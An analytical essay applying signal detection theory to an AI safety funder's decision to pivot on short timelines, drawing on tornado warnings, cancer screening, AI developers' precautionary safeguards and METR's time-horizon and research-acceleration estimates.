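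Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence of 1% to 30% with a medium one of 40% to 60%. At low prevalence, people's criteria were stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while discriminability did not change reliably. The effect did not differ significantly between professionals and novices. The true average may be smaller than 1.8, because effects tended to be larger in small studies, which can indicate publication bias. The researchers also lacked usable data for more than half of the comparisons that met their inclusion criteria.

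A higher miss rate for rare targets can be optimal, because in signal detection theory the best criterion becomes stricter as the base rate falls. Suppose a searcher considers misses and false alarms equally bad and, when half the bags contain a target, misses 10% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other bags. With the best criterion, the searcher would miss 34% of targets if 10% of bags contained one, and 70% if only 1% did. The miss rates in many experiments are no higher than this. They are still worrying for bombs and tumours, because missing one is far worse than a false alarm.

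*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward reduces the low-prevalence effect, although people still find common targets more readily than rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven other remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including working in pairs and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that increased detection was inserting short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

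Some of the misses may not be caused by the criterion. When people have answered "no target" hundreds of times, they may press the key too quickly. In one experiment, participants caught many of these mistakes when they could correct their last answer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses to lapses of attention.

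Feedback also has a large effect. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted about one standard deviation more when people learned after every trial whether they were right. At low prevalence, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, which may teach people to expect nothing. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the shift reverses, and people include more borderline cases in a category as it becomes rare.

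### What carries over to a pivot

In most of these experiments, people make hundreds of choices and learn within seconds whether each was right, whereas a funder that pivots makes one choice and may wait years to find out. The evidence on whether even short delays matter is mixed. In *Is There a Criterion in Criterial Learning?*, Crossley, Pelzer and Ashby (2026) had 59 students learn where to divide striped discs into two categories by the thickness or angle of the stripes. Students who waited 3.5 seconds for feedback learned more slowly than those who waited half a second, but the difference disappears if the analysis includes the poorest performers, whom the researchers had excluded as outliers. In the Texas disease experiment, giving feedback only after every fifth trial made no significant difference.

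Results from delays of seconds are weak evidence about delays of years. But a funder with only one decision to make cannot learn a criterion by trial and error, whatever the delay, so the explanation based on the shallow earnings curve does not apply. Changing the feedback would not help with a single pivot either, although it might help an organisation that makes many smaller funding decisions.

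The weak response to costs is more likely to carry over to real funders. It appeared in the alarm experiments even though the students knew the exact penalties, chose the threshold deliberately and had no time limit. A real funder has only rough estimates of its costs, which are easier to ignore than a penalty on a screen. A funder also has more reason than a student to care about being right for its own sake, because donors and peers will notice a mistaken pivot. But the students could earn at most about $7, and a funder deciding how to use its whole budget would presumably think harder about what each error would cost.

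It is less certain whether base rates would still have more influence than costs. The students knew the fault rate, and the people sorting dots could learn how common each category was from hundreds of examples. A funder has neither a known rate nor hundreds of examples to learn from. Some organisations might give an uncertain base rate too little weight and respond mainly to vivid accounts of what a miss would do. They would then pivot too readily, the opposite of the error in the earlier example.

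The low-prevalence effect seems least likely to apply to the decision to pivot. A board that debates a change of strategy for months is unlikely to get it wrong because of a hasty response or a lapse of attention. The effect is more plausible for staff who read every new model release and benchmark result to decide which ones to show the board. Their work is repetitive, and most of what they read will not justify a change of strategy. However, they rarely get clear feedback, so they might instead treat weaker and weaker evidence as alarming. An organisation could check for both kinds of drift by mixing a few old reports into the new ones and seeing whether staff still rate them as before.

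Botzer and colleagues recommend calculating thresholds from a formal model wherever possible, instead of leaving people to choose them. A funder following this advice would estimate the cost ratio, then calculate the probability at which it will act, before looking at the latest evidence. If that probability feels too low, the funder should ask whether it has left out a real cost, such as the loss of experienced staff, or just dislikes the prospect that most of its pivots will be wrong.

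## Records of real warnings, from tornadoes to AI developers

Weather forecasters and cancer screeners face the funder's problem thousands of times a year and usually find out afterwards whether they were right, so they can measure their error rates and see what happens when they move a threshold. AI developers and AI safety organisations have begun to act on uncertain evidence about AI, but they have no such record.

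### Tornado warnings since 1986

The US National Weather Service issues a warning when its forecasters think a tornado is about to form or has touched down. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) applied signal detection theory to the warnings from 1986 to 2016 to separate the quality of the forecasters' evidence from their readiness to warn. The table gives some of the paper's yearly figures.

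| Year | Warned before touchdown | Warned during the tornado | Never warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 1995 | 53% | 7% | 40% |
| 2003 | 72% | 8% | 21% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2014 | 47% | 12% | 41% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

The hit rate rose for two reasons. In the early 1990s d′ increased, probably because the Weather Service installed a new radar network. In the late 1990s d′ stayed about the same, and forecasters caught more tornadoes by warning on weaker evidence. d′ rose again in the early 2000s.

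After 2011 the hit rate fell by about 15 percentage points, although d′ did not change. Tornadoes had devastated Joplin, Missouri, and several other places that spring, and official reviews then called for fewer false alarms. Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters responded by raising their threshold. Changes in the severity of tornadoes explain less than a tenth of the fall. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, where nobody was pressing for fewer false alarms, hardly changed. Forecasters also cut the usual length of a tornado warning from 45 minutes to 30, which accounts for some of the lost hits. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, found the same decline but could not establish its cause.

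Most of the extra misses were weak tornadoes. For many years after 2000, forecasters warned in advance of about 90% of tornadoes in the fourth of the six damage categories, compared with 60% to 70% in the lowest two. After 2011, the share warned of in advance fell most in the lowest two categories. Counting every missed tornado as equally harmful would therefore exaggerate the harm done by the higher threshold.

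### What the forecasters' threshold implies about costs

Weather services report false alarms as a false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. Around 2008 to 2011 this ratio was about 75%. The false-alarm rate also depends on how many storms forecasters considered but did not warn about, a number the Weather Service does not record. Brooks and Correia assume tornadoes make up 10% of the cases forecasters consider. They describe the figure as arbitrary, but think 5% is probably too low and 20% too high.

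With that assumption, we can work out from the record how the forecasters were weighing the two errors. From 2008 to 2011 they gave advance warning of 66% of tornadoes. Out of every 100 cases, 10 would be tornadoes, and the forecasters would catch 6.6 of them. If three warnings in four were false, they would also raise about 20 false alarms in the other 90 cases, a false-alarm rate of 22%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.2 and a critical likelihood ratio of 1.24. The odds against a tornado are 9 to 1, so this threshold would be best if the cost ratio were 9/1.24, or 7.3. From 2013 to 2016 the hit rate was 51%. With the same d′, the critical likelihood ratio is about 2 and the cost ratio is 4.5.

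| Assumed base rate | Implied cost ratio, 2008–11 | Implied cost ratio, 2013–16 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.4 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 3.7 |

The implied cost ratio falls whichever base rate is right, so the forecasters did start to treat false alarms as worse relative to misses. How bad they thought a miss was before 2012 is much less certain, because the estimate doubles across the range of plausible base rates, even with three decades of records and more than a thousand tornadoes a year.

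In the middle row, the higher threshold should have lowered the false-alarm ratio only from 75% to about 68%. Forecasters lost roughly two percentage points of detection for each point they cut from the false-alarm ratio, which matches Brooks and Correia's calculation.

Whether that was a good exchange depends on how bad each kind of error is, but the Weather Service sets separate official goals for the two. It aims to detect at least 72% of tornadoes, keep the false-alarm ratio at 71% or below, and give at least 13 minutes' notice. Bewley and colleagues report that it has met the false-alarm goal in 9 of the 12 years since 2011 and has met neither of the others. With a base rate of 10%, forecasters would need a d′ of about 1.4 to meet the first two goals together. With a d′ of 1.2, they can meet either one by moving their threshold, but not both. The official detection measure gives partial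 credit for late warnings, so the true gap may be smaller. Brooks and Correia recommend setting the two goals jointly.

### Whether false alarms cost lives

When a warning is a false alarm, people lose the time they spend sheltering. If the false alarm also makes them ignore the next warning, it reduces the value of future hits, and forecasters should warn less readily than the lost time alone would justify.

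The best evidence for such an effect comes from Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), which compared casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed more people in places with more false alarms, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in the local false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Longer notice reduced casualties by about as much as false alarms increased them, so Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives just by trading one kind of error for the other. Simmons has since said, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that reducing false alarms has merit even if forecasters miss more storms.

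Casualty figures cannot show whether people ignored a warning, and surveys that ask people directly have produced conflicting results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, but they did not perceive a higher false alarm rate than people elsewhere did. This is odd if repeated false alarms work by reducing trust, since people would presumably have to notice them first.

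Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern states and found no link between a county's false-alarm ratio and how people responded to warnings. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. But about 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false, which leaves little variation to measure. The effect of false alarms on casualties may well be real, but its size is too uncertain to put into a formula.

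Brooks and Correia knew of no attempt to estimate what the two errors cost. Ugarov (2023), in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, later supplied many of the numbers. He valued deaths using the "value of a statistical life", economists' standard figure for reductions in small risks of death, and valued sheltering time by what people could otherwise have done with it. He estimated that ordinary tornado warnings are worth $96 million to $140 million a year after subtracting the cost of sheltering, and that warnings stating the probability of a tornado would be worth a further $76 million to $139 million.

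Much of the extra value of a probability forecast comes from letting people choose their own thresholds. A yes-or-no warning applies the forecaster's threshold to everyone, whether they would lose a few minutes of television or an evening's wages by taking shelter. With a probability, each household can take into account what it would lose. An AI safety organisation could likewise help its peers by publishing its probability of a short-timeline world along with its decision. The decision may mislead a peer with a different cost ratio, but that peer can still use the probability to make its own.

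### A cancer test with more than one cut-off

The faecal immunochemical test, or FIT, measures traces of blood in a stool sample, which can be a sign of bowel cancer. Anyone whose result is above the cut-off is offered a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. England is lowering its cut-off from 120 micrograms of blood per gram of stool to 80. The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented in line with UK NSC* (2026) traces the change to a 2018 recommendation. The lower cut-off will apply across the country by March 2028, according to Hospital Healthcare's *FIT threshold triggering bowel cancer investigation to be lowered*.

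Planners could predict the effects of the new cut-off because laboratories record the amount of blood in each sample and colonoscopies show who has cancer. NHS England (2026) expects to offer 35% more screening colonoscopies a year. About 2 in 100 people screened now need further tests, and Pharmacy Business' *NHS to lower threshold for bowel cancer screening* reports that this may rise to 3. In return, the RCGP, the professional body for British family doctors, expects screening to find 663 more cancers and 2,017 more high-risk polyps, growths that may turn into cancer. Cancer Research UK (2026) expects late diagnoses and deaths from bowel cancer to fall by around 6%.

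These figures describe the effect of changing the threshold, which is what someone choosing a threshold needs to know. People with between 80 and 120 micrograms of blood are less likely to have cancer than those above 120, so the success rate of all colonoscopies to date would overstate the success rate of the extra ones. Similarly, a funder thinking of acting on slightly weaker evidence should ask how often the additional pivots would be right, because they will be right less often than its pivots as a whole.

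Doctors use a lower cut-off for patients who already have symptoms. The RCGP cites national guidance that suggests an urgent referral at 10 micrograms, an eighth of the new screening level. The base rate of cancer is higher among these patients, so weaker evidence is enough to refer them.

A threshold such as the English cut-off can also depend on things other than how harmful each of the two errors is. A health service can only lower its cut-off if it has enough staff and equipment for the extra colonoscopies. If it doesn't, the cut-off depends on how many appointments are available, and a high cut-off would not mean that doctors considered a missed cancer a minor error.

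*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example of choosing a threshold by weighing how bad each outcome would be. The model estimates each patient's probability of having a disease, in a group where 41% have it. This method sets the threshold at 6%, which treats a miss as about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 31% gives the fewest errors. Applying the published error rates to 1,000 patients gives these results.

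| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Total loss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 | 238 | about 360 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 | 138 | about 860 |

Doctors using the lower threshold would make 100 more errors and do less than half as much harm.

If the model's probabilities were accurate, the threshold with the fewest errors would be 50%, the probability at which to act when both kinds of error are equally bad. The best threshold was instead 31%, which suggests that patients the model rated at, say, 40% had the disease more than half the time. The doctors can discover and correct for this because they know which patients turned out to be ill.

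### What the records make possible

Forecasters and screeners can set thresholds from data because they have many cases with known outcomes. Bewley and colleagues count about 1,400 tornadoes a year. The signal is also fairly stable. A reading of 80 micrograms of blood means much the same this year as last, and when a new radar changes the signal, forecasters can measure the difference after a few seasons of storms. They and screeners can also count the consequences, such as deaths, hours and colonoscopies.

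Even so, the benefits of warnings are hard to count. When Bewley and colleagues recommended that the Weather Service judge its warnings by lives and money saved, the agency's parent body agreed only in part. Fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, so the number of deaths in a year is a poor measure of how good the warnings were. Most of the financial loss is damage to buildings, which no warning could prevent.

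The forecasters did not use a calculation either when they raised their threshold after 2011. They were responding to public criticism after a disaster, and nobody had estimated the harm from misses and false alarms. Good records made it possible to see the change afterwards.

### Reading a cost ratio from a decision

The tornado calculation inferred costs from behaviour over thousands of cases. A single decision also carries some information about costs, if the decision-maker's probability is known. For someone who acts at a probability p, rearranging the formula for the action probability gives:

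miss cost / false-alarm cost ≥ (1 − p) / p

Someone who pivots at a probability of 10% therefore treats a miss as at least 9 times as bad as a false alarm, while someone who doesn't pivot at 10% treats it as at most 9 times as bad. An organisation that didn't pivot at 10% but did at 20% would be treating a miss as between 4 and 9 times as bad as a false alarm.

The result is only a lower bound because people often act when the probability is well above their threshold. About one tornado warning in four is followed by a tornado, and putting 25% into the formula gives a cost ratio of at least 3. This is consistent with the earlier figure of 7.3, because 25% is the average probability over all warnings, while the weakest evidence on which the forecasters would warn corresponds to a probability of about 12%.

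The probability and the miss must also refer to the same event. In Ugarov's internet survey, 59% of people expected to take some protective action if there were a 10% chance of a tornado within 10 miles. If one in 100 such tornadoes would hit their own home, their chance of being hit would be 0.1%, and acting would imply that they think being hit is at least 999 times as bad as an interrupted evening. Using the 10% figure instead would give a minimum of only 9. Similarly, if an organisation pivots because it thinks AI might automate research within three years, we can learn from its decision how it values its work in that world. To infer how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be, we would also need its estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how much its own work would help.

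A further problem arises when acting brings a benefit b in both worlds. The condition then becomes:

miss cost / false-alarm cost ≥ (1 − p) / p − b / (p × false-alarm cost)

Suppose an organisation pivots at a 10% probability, and the pivot also pleases its donors. We count that benefit separately from the harm of a miss or a false alarm. Without the benefit, the decision implies that the organisation considers a miss at least 9 times as bad as a false alarm. If the benefit is half as large as the harm of a false alarm, that lower bound falls to 4. If it is nine-tenths as large, the bound falls to zero, and we can't infer from the decision how bad the organisation thinks a miss would be. At low probabilities, a modest side benefit can account for a decision that looks like extreme caution.

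### Safeguards for a danger nobody could rule out

Anthropic made a decision of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but applied the safeguards because it could not rule it out.

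Anthropic's evidence came from comparisons with earlier models. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks that stand in for parts of weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some of the outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from Opus 4 reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. Anthropic also said that it takes longer to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold when the model is close to it, and that it was still evaluating Opus 4.

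The company had made much of the decision before it had this evidence. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It said it wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected that starting early would give it time to improve them through use.

Anthropic describes the safeguards but does not estimate how much harm either error would do. Other AI models screen conversations and block a narrow range of content, at first only on biological weapons. They sometimes block legitimate requests, and they add what the company calls a moderate amount of computing. Vetted users can get exemptions. If the safeguards prove unnecessary for Opus 4, Anthropic may go back to the weaker set. A false alarm would therefore do fairly little harm and be fairly easy to undo.

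It is much harder to infer from the decision how bad Anthropic considered a miss, because "could not rule out" is not a probability. If Anthropic thought there was a 1% chance that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, it was treating a miss as at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If it thought the chance was 50%, it was treating a miss as at least as bad as a false alarm. The wish for early practice weakens the inference further, since practice was useful whether or not the model was dangerous and is the kind of benefit that b represents.

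A second decision could in principle narrow the range. Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Opus 4 and left it under the weaker safeguards. Anthropic published no probabilities of danger for the two models, but if it had put them at, to use invented figures, 2% for Sonnet 4 and 10% for Opus 4, its cost ratio would lie between 9 and 49. Anthropic also planned to practise on its most advanced model, which could explain why it treated the two models differently even if it thought them equally dangerous.

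Anthropic could have delayed the model's release until it finished its evaluation. Applying the safeguards let it release on time, so a commercial motive and a cautious one would have favoured the same choice. A developer deciding whether to cancel a release on the same evidence would lose far more from a false alarm, and its decision would be better evidence of how seriously it took the danger.

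A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused by the distinction between a model that has reached the ASL-3 threshold and one that a company treats as if it had. The distinction makes sense if the company acts even when the danger is less than 50% likely, but outsiders can't check whether it applies its rule consistently unless it says how likely the danger must be before it acts.

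OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same for GPT-5 the following month. Evidence can fall short of definitive at almost any probability below certainty, so we can't infer a useful limit on OpenAI's cost ratio from these decisions either.

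A funder should be careful about borrowing the developers' "cannot rule it out" standard. It is reasonable for safeguards that a company can switch off again, but an organisation that used it to decide whether to pivot would act on almost any evidence, because hardly anyone can rule out a short timeline. If a funder's action probability is 16.7% and it puts the chance of a short-timeline world at 10%, it should stay, even though it has not ruled that world out.

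### A careers organisation changes its focus

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, made the decision closest to the funder's. In April 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. It thought AGI, meaning AI roughly as capable as humans across most kinds of work, could plausibly arrive by 2030. It kept its existing material on other problems available.

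Suppose the leaders of 80,000 Hours had put the probability of AGI by 2030 at 30%. The formula would then give a cost ratio of at least 2.3. But the organization had for years ranked the risks of advanced AI among the world's most pressing problems. If it believed that more work on AI would be worth doing even on long timelines, the change would do little harm if AGI came later, and might even help. It could then have made the same decision at a probability of 5%, without thinking that a miss would be especially bad.

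The announcement was also only partly a pivot in the sense used here, because it changed the subject of the advice more than how soon the advice has an effect. A student who reads a careers guide today may still need years of training. A clearer test would be how the organisation divides its effort between students and experienced professionals who could change jobs within months. Moving towards the professionals would make little sense on long timelines unless they were also the better audience in general, so that choice would be better evidence of how the organisation weighs a miss against a false alarm.

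## How well measurements of AI progress tell short timelines from long ones

Most of the examples so far gave the funder's evidence a d′ of 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. A real funder would need to know how well real measurements separate a short-timeline world from a long-timeline one. Even a very precise measurement is useless for this if it would give the same result in both.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

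The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in 2 hours and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. METR then runs an AI system on each task six times, and a program scores each run as a success or a failure.

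Next, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. For a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve gives the probability of success, p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A more capable system has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. For example, a system with an α of 4.8 and a β of 0.6 has a horizon of 2⁸ minutes, or a little over four hours. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, is about 52 minutes, a fifth as long.

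A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of similar length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that repeated runs on the same task all ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Extra runs on the same task therefore add little information, and the precision of a horizon estimate depends mostly on how many different tasks METR has.

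Until recently, METR's task suite had few long tasks. The January suite listed 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Cotra predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. After seeing the noisy result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. In November, METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. Her first guess now looks closer, although the new tasks differ from the ones she had in mind.

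### A steady trend with an uncertain destination

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November results, which show time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. Nine days later, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's trend depends on its figures for how long tasks take humans. METR treats these figures as exact, though some are based on only a few successful human attempts and others are an expert's guess.

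The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

Both results make sense, because multiplying every human time by the same number moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. But an error that grows with task length could change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, it would have recorded times that were too short for those tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than they appear to. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

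Not knowing what horizon fully automated AI research requires matters more to the funder than a four-month error. If horizons continue to double every 3.6 months, they will go from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in just under two years. If they return to doubling every seven months, roughly the long-run pace before 2025, that will take over three and a half years. So if a working year is required, the doubling time determines whether horizons reach it within the funder's three-year limit. If a working month is enough, they will reach it within three years at either pace. If AI research also needs abilities that METR's tasks don't measure, even a very long horizon on these tasks may not be enough.

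Cotra suggests that a fairly short horizon might be enough, because people usually divide a project that takes months into smaller tasks. Systems that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing the work among themselves. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a project well can itself be a long task.

Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to distrust any projection to longer tasks. They estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and compared this with how long the task takes people. The two rise together over most of the range, but tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again, or rises steeply, among tasks longer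 than those METR has tested.

### Tasks without an answer key

METR's tasks are easier to score than most real work. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, works best where a program can check the answer. AI systems could therefore improve rapidly on such tasks while remaining poor at choosing research directions or judging ambiguous results, in which case timelines could still be long.

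METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

To illustrate with invented numbers how the two findings might combine, suppose the rapid doubling had an 80% chance of occurring in a short-timeline world and a 50% chance in a long-timeline one, a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Suppose also that the poor results on judgement had a 60% chance in the short-timeline world and a 90% chance in the long-timeline one, a ratio of 0.67. If the two findings were independent within each world, the combined ratio would be 1.07. The funder's probability would then rise only from 20% to 21%, whereas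 the trend alone would raise it to 29%.

The same measurement can also count for or against short timelines, depending on what a person expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated that horizons were growing about 50% faster than they had historically. But he had seen reasonable arguments that they might reach eight hours by August 2025, and they had not.

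### Benchmarks compared with work inside the companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about how their staff use AI. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios rise to 133 and 177 when Naam uses the best model as of 1 September. That model's benchmark horizon is 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He concludes that the charts badly misrepresent what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

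Part of the largest gap comes from Naam's method. He converted his figure of 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's own measurement in November was up to 27 hours at 50% success, and an 80% horizon is always shorter. If the 80% horizon was a fifth as long, as in the earlier example, it was about 5.4 hours, and the ratio to OpenAI's figure falls from 133 to 27.

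A ratio of 27 is still large, but METR had warned of gaps like this. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and it has found that AI systems do much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

Some requests at work may also be impossible, which Naam lists as an objection to his argument. If 10% of requests are impossible, a system must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the curve in the earlier example, this makes its 80% horizon 2.2 times shorter. If 19% are impossible, the horizon is about 32 times shorter, which would account for nearly the whole gap for OpenAI. If more than 20% are impossible, no system can reach 80% at any task length.

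Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Impossible requests would not explain this if their share stayed the same, because the internal horizon would still double as often as the benchmark one. The slower growth is his best evidence for a long timeline, but it covers only four months, in which the trend predicts little more than one doubling. Staff may also have given the newer models harder work.

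If the internal horizon grew as fast as the benchmark horizon, a constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or about 18 months. That is half the funder's three-year limit, so the gap matters even if Naam is wrong about the growth rate. Records of real research work are also closer to the milestone than software tests are, so they may differ more between the two worlds. That would give them a higher d′ even if they are noisier.

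### What one report from inside Anthropic is worth

METR's assessment of Anthropic looked at the milestone more directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main estimate, based on Anthropic's version of the ECI, was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

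METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

To use the estimate as a score, the funder must judge how probable it would be in short-timeline worlds and in long-timeline ones. The next table assumes that such assessments would report an average speed-up of 2 in short-timeline worlds and either 1.3 or 1.6 in long-timeline worlds. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 1.3 as the top of the range that Greenblatt had expected for this year. The 1.6 figure allows for the possibility that AI can speed up research a good deal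 without being close to automating it. Because the table treats speed-ups as ratios, the spread is one standard deviation expressed as a factor. The base rate is 20%.

| Average in long-timeline worlds | Spread | d′ | Probability of a short timeline if the estimate is 1.9 | If the estimate is 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.17 | 2.7 | 80% | 2% |
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 28% | 15% |
| 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 21% | 15% |

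The spread in the top row comes from METR's confidence interval, which covers only the statistical error in one analysis of the data. A funder that put this interval straight into the formula would become far too confident. The funder should use a wider spread, because other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and because companies could progress at different speeds in worlds with equally long timelines.

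METR obtained the lower estimate of 1.4 when it included other developers' models. With an action probability of 16.7%, the funder should pivot if 1.9 is right and stay if 1.4 is right, whichever row it uses. METR offers two explanations for the difference. If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, 1.9 probably exaggerates the acceleration. If Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, 1.9 may be the better estimate of Anthropic's progress.

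The shape of the data is also open to interpretation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that it also fits quite well with a one-time jump at Claude Mythos, a larger line of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. A single jump is weaker evidence of a short timeline than continuing acceleration, because it may not happen again. Mowshowitz writes that a jump with no change of pace could fit the public models alone, but that the unreleased models rule this out. A funder that relied on public releases would therefore have missed the most informative data.

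Most of the other informative evidence is missing from the published report. Anthropic said its redactions protect information that could help other AI developers. It would probably want to protect that information whether timelines are short or long, so the funder can learn little about timelines from the redactions. But because of them, the funder has to rely on METR's judgement.

METR's record gives some reason to trust that judgement. In May, METR (2026) rejected part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, finding that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. Mowshowitz also reports that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration. Both facts suggest that METR would not endorse just any claim of rapid progress, so its endorsement of this one gives the funder some information.

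There were also pressures in the other direction. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

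Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, regards the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The funder's short-timeline world depends only on whether AI will soon automate AI research. Whether progress then keeps accelerating affects how much harm a miss would do, so counting evidence of that as further evidence of a short timeline would be a mistake.

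### Noticing when a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

A noisy estimate close to a threshold can't show which side the true value is on. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. If the 1.97 figure had the same statistical error as METR's later estimate, there would be about a 46% chance that the true value was above 2.

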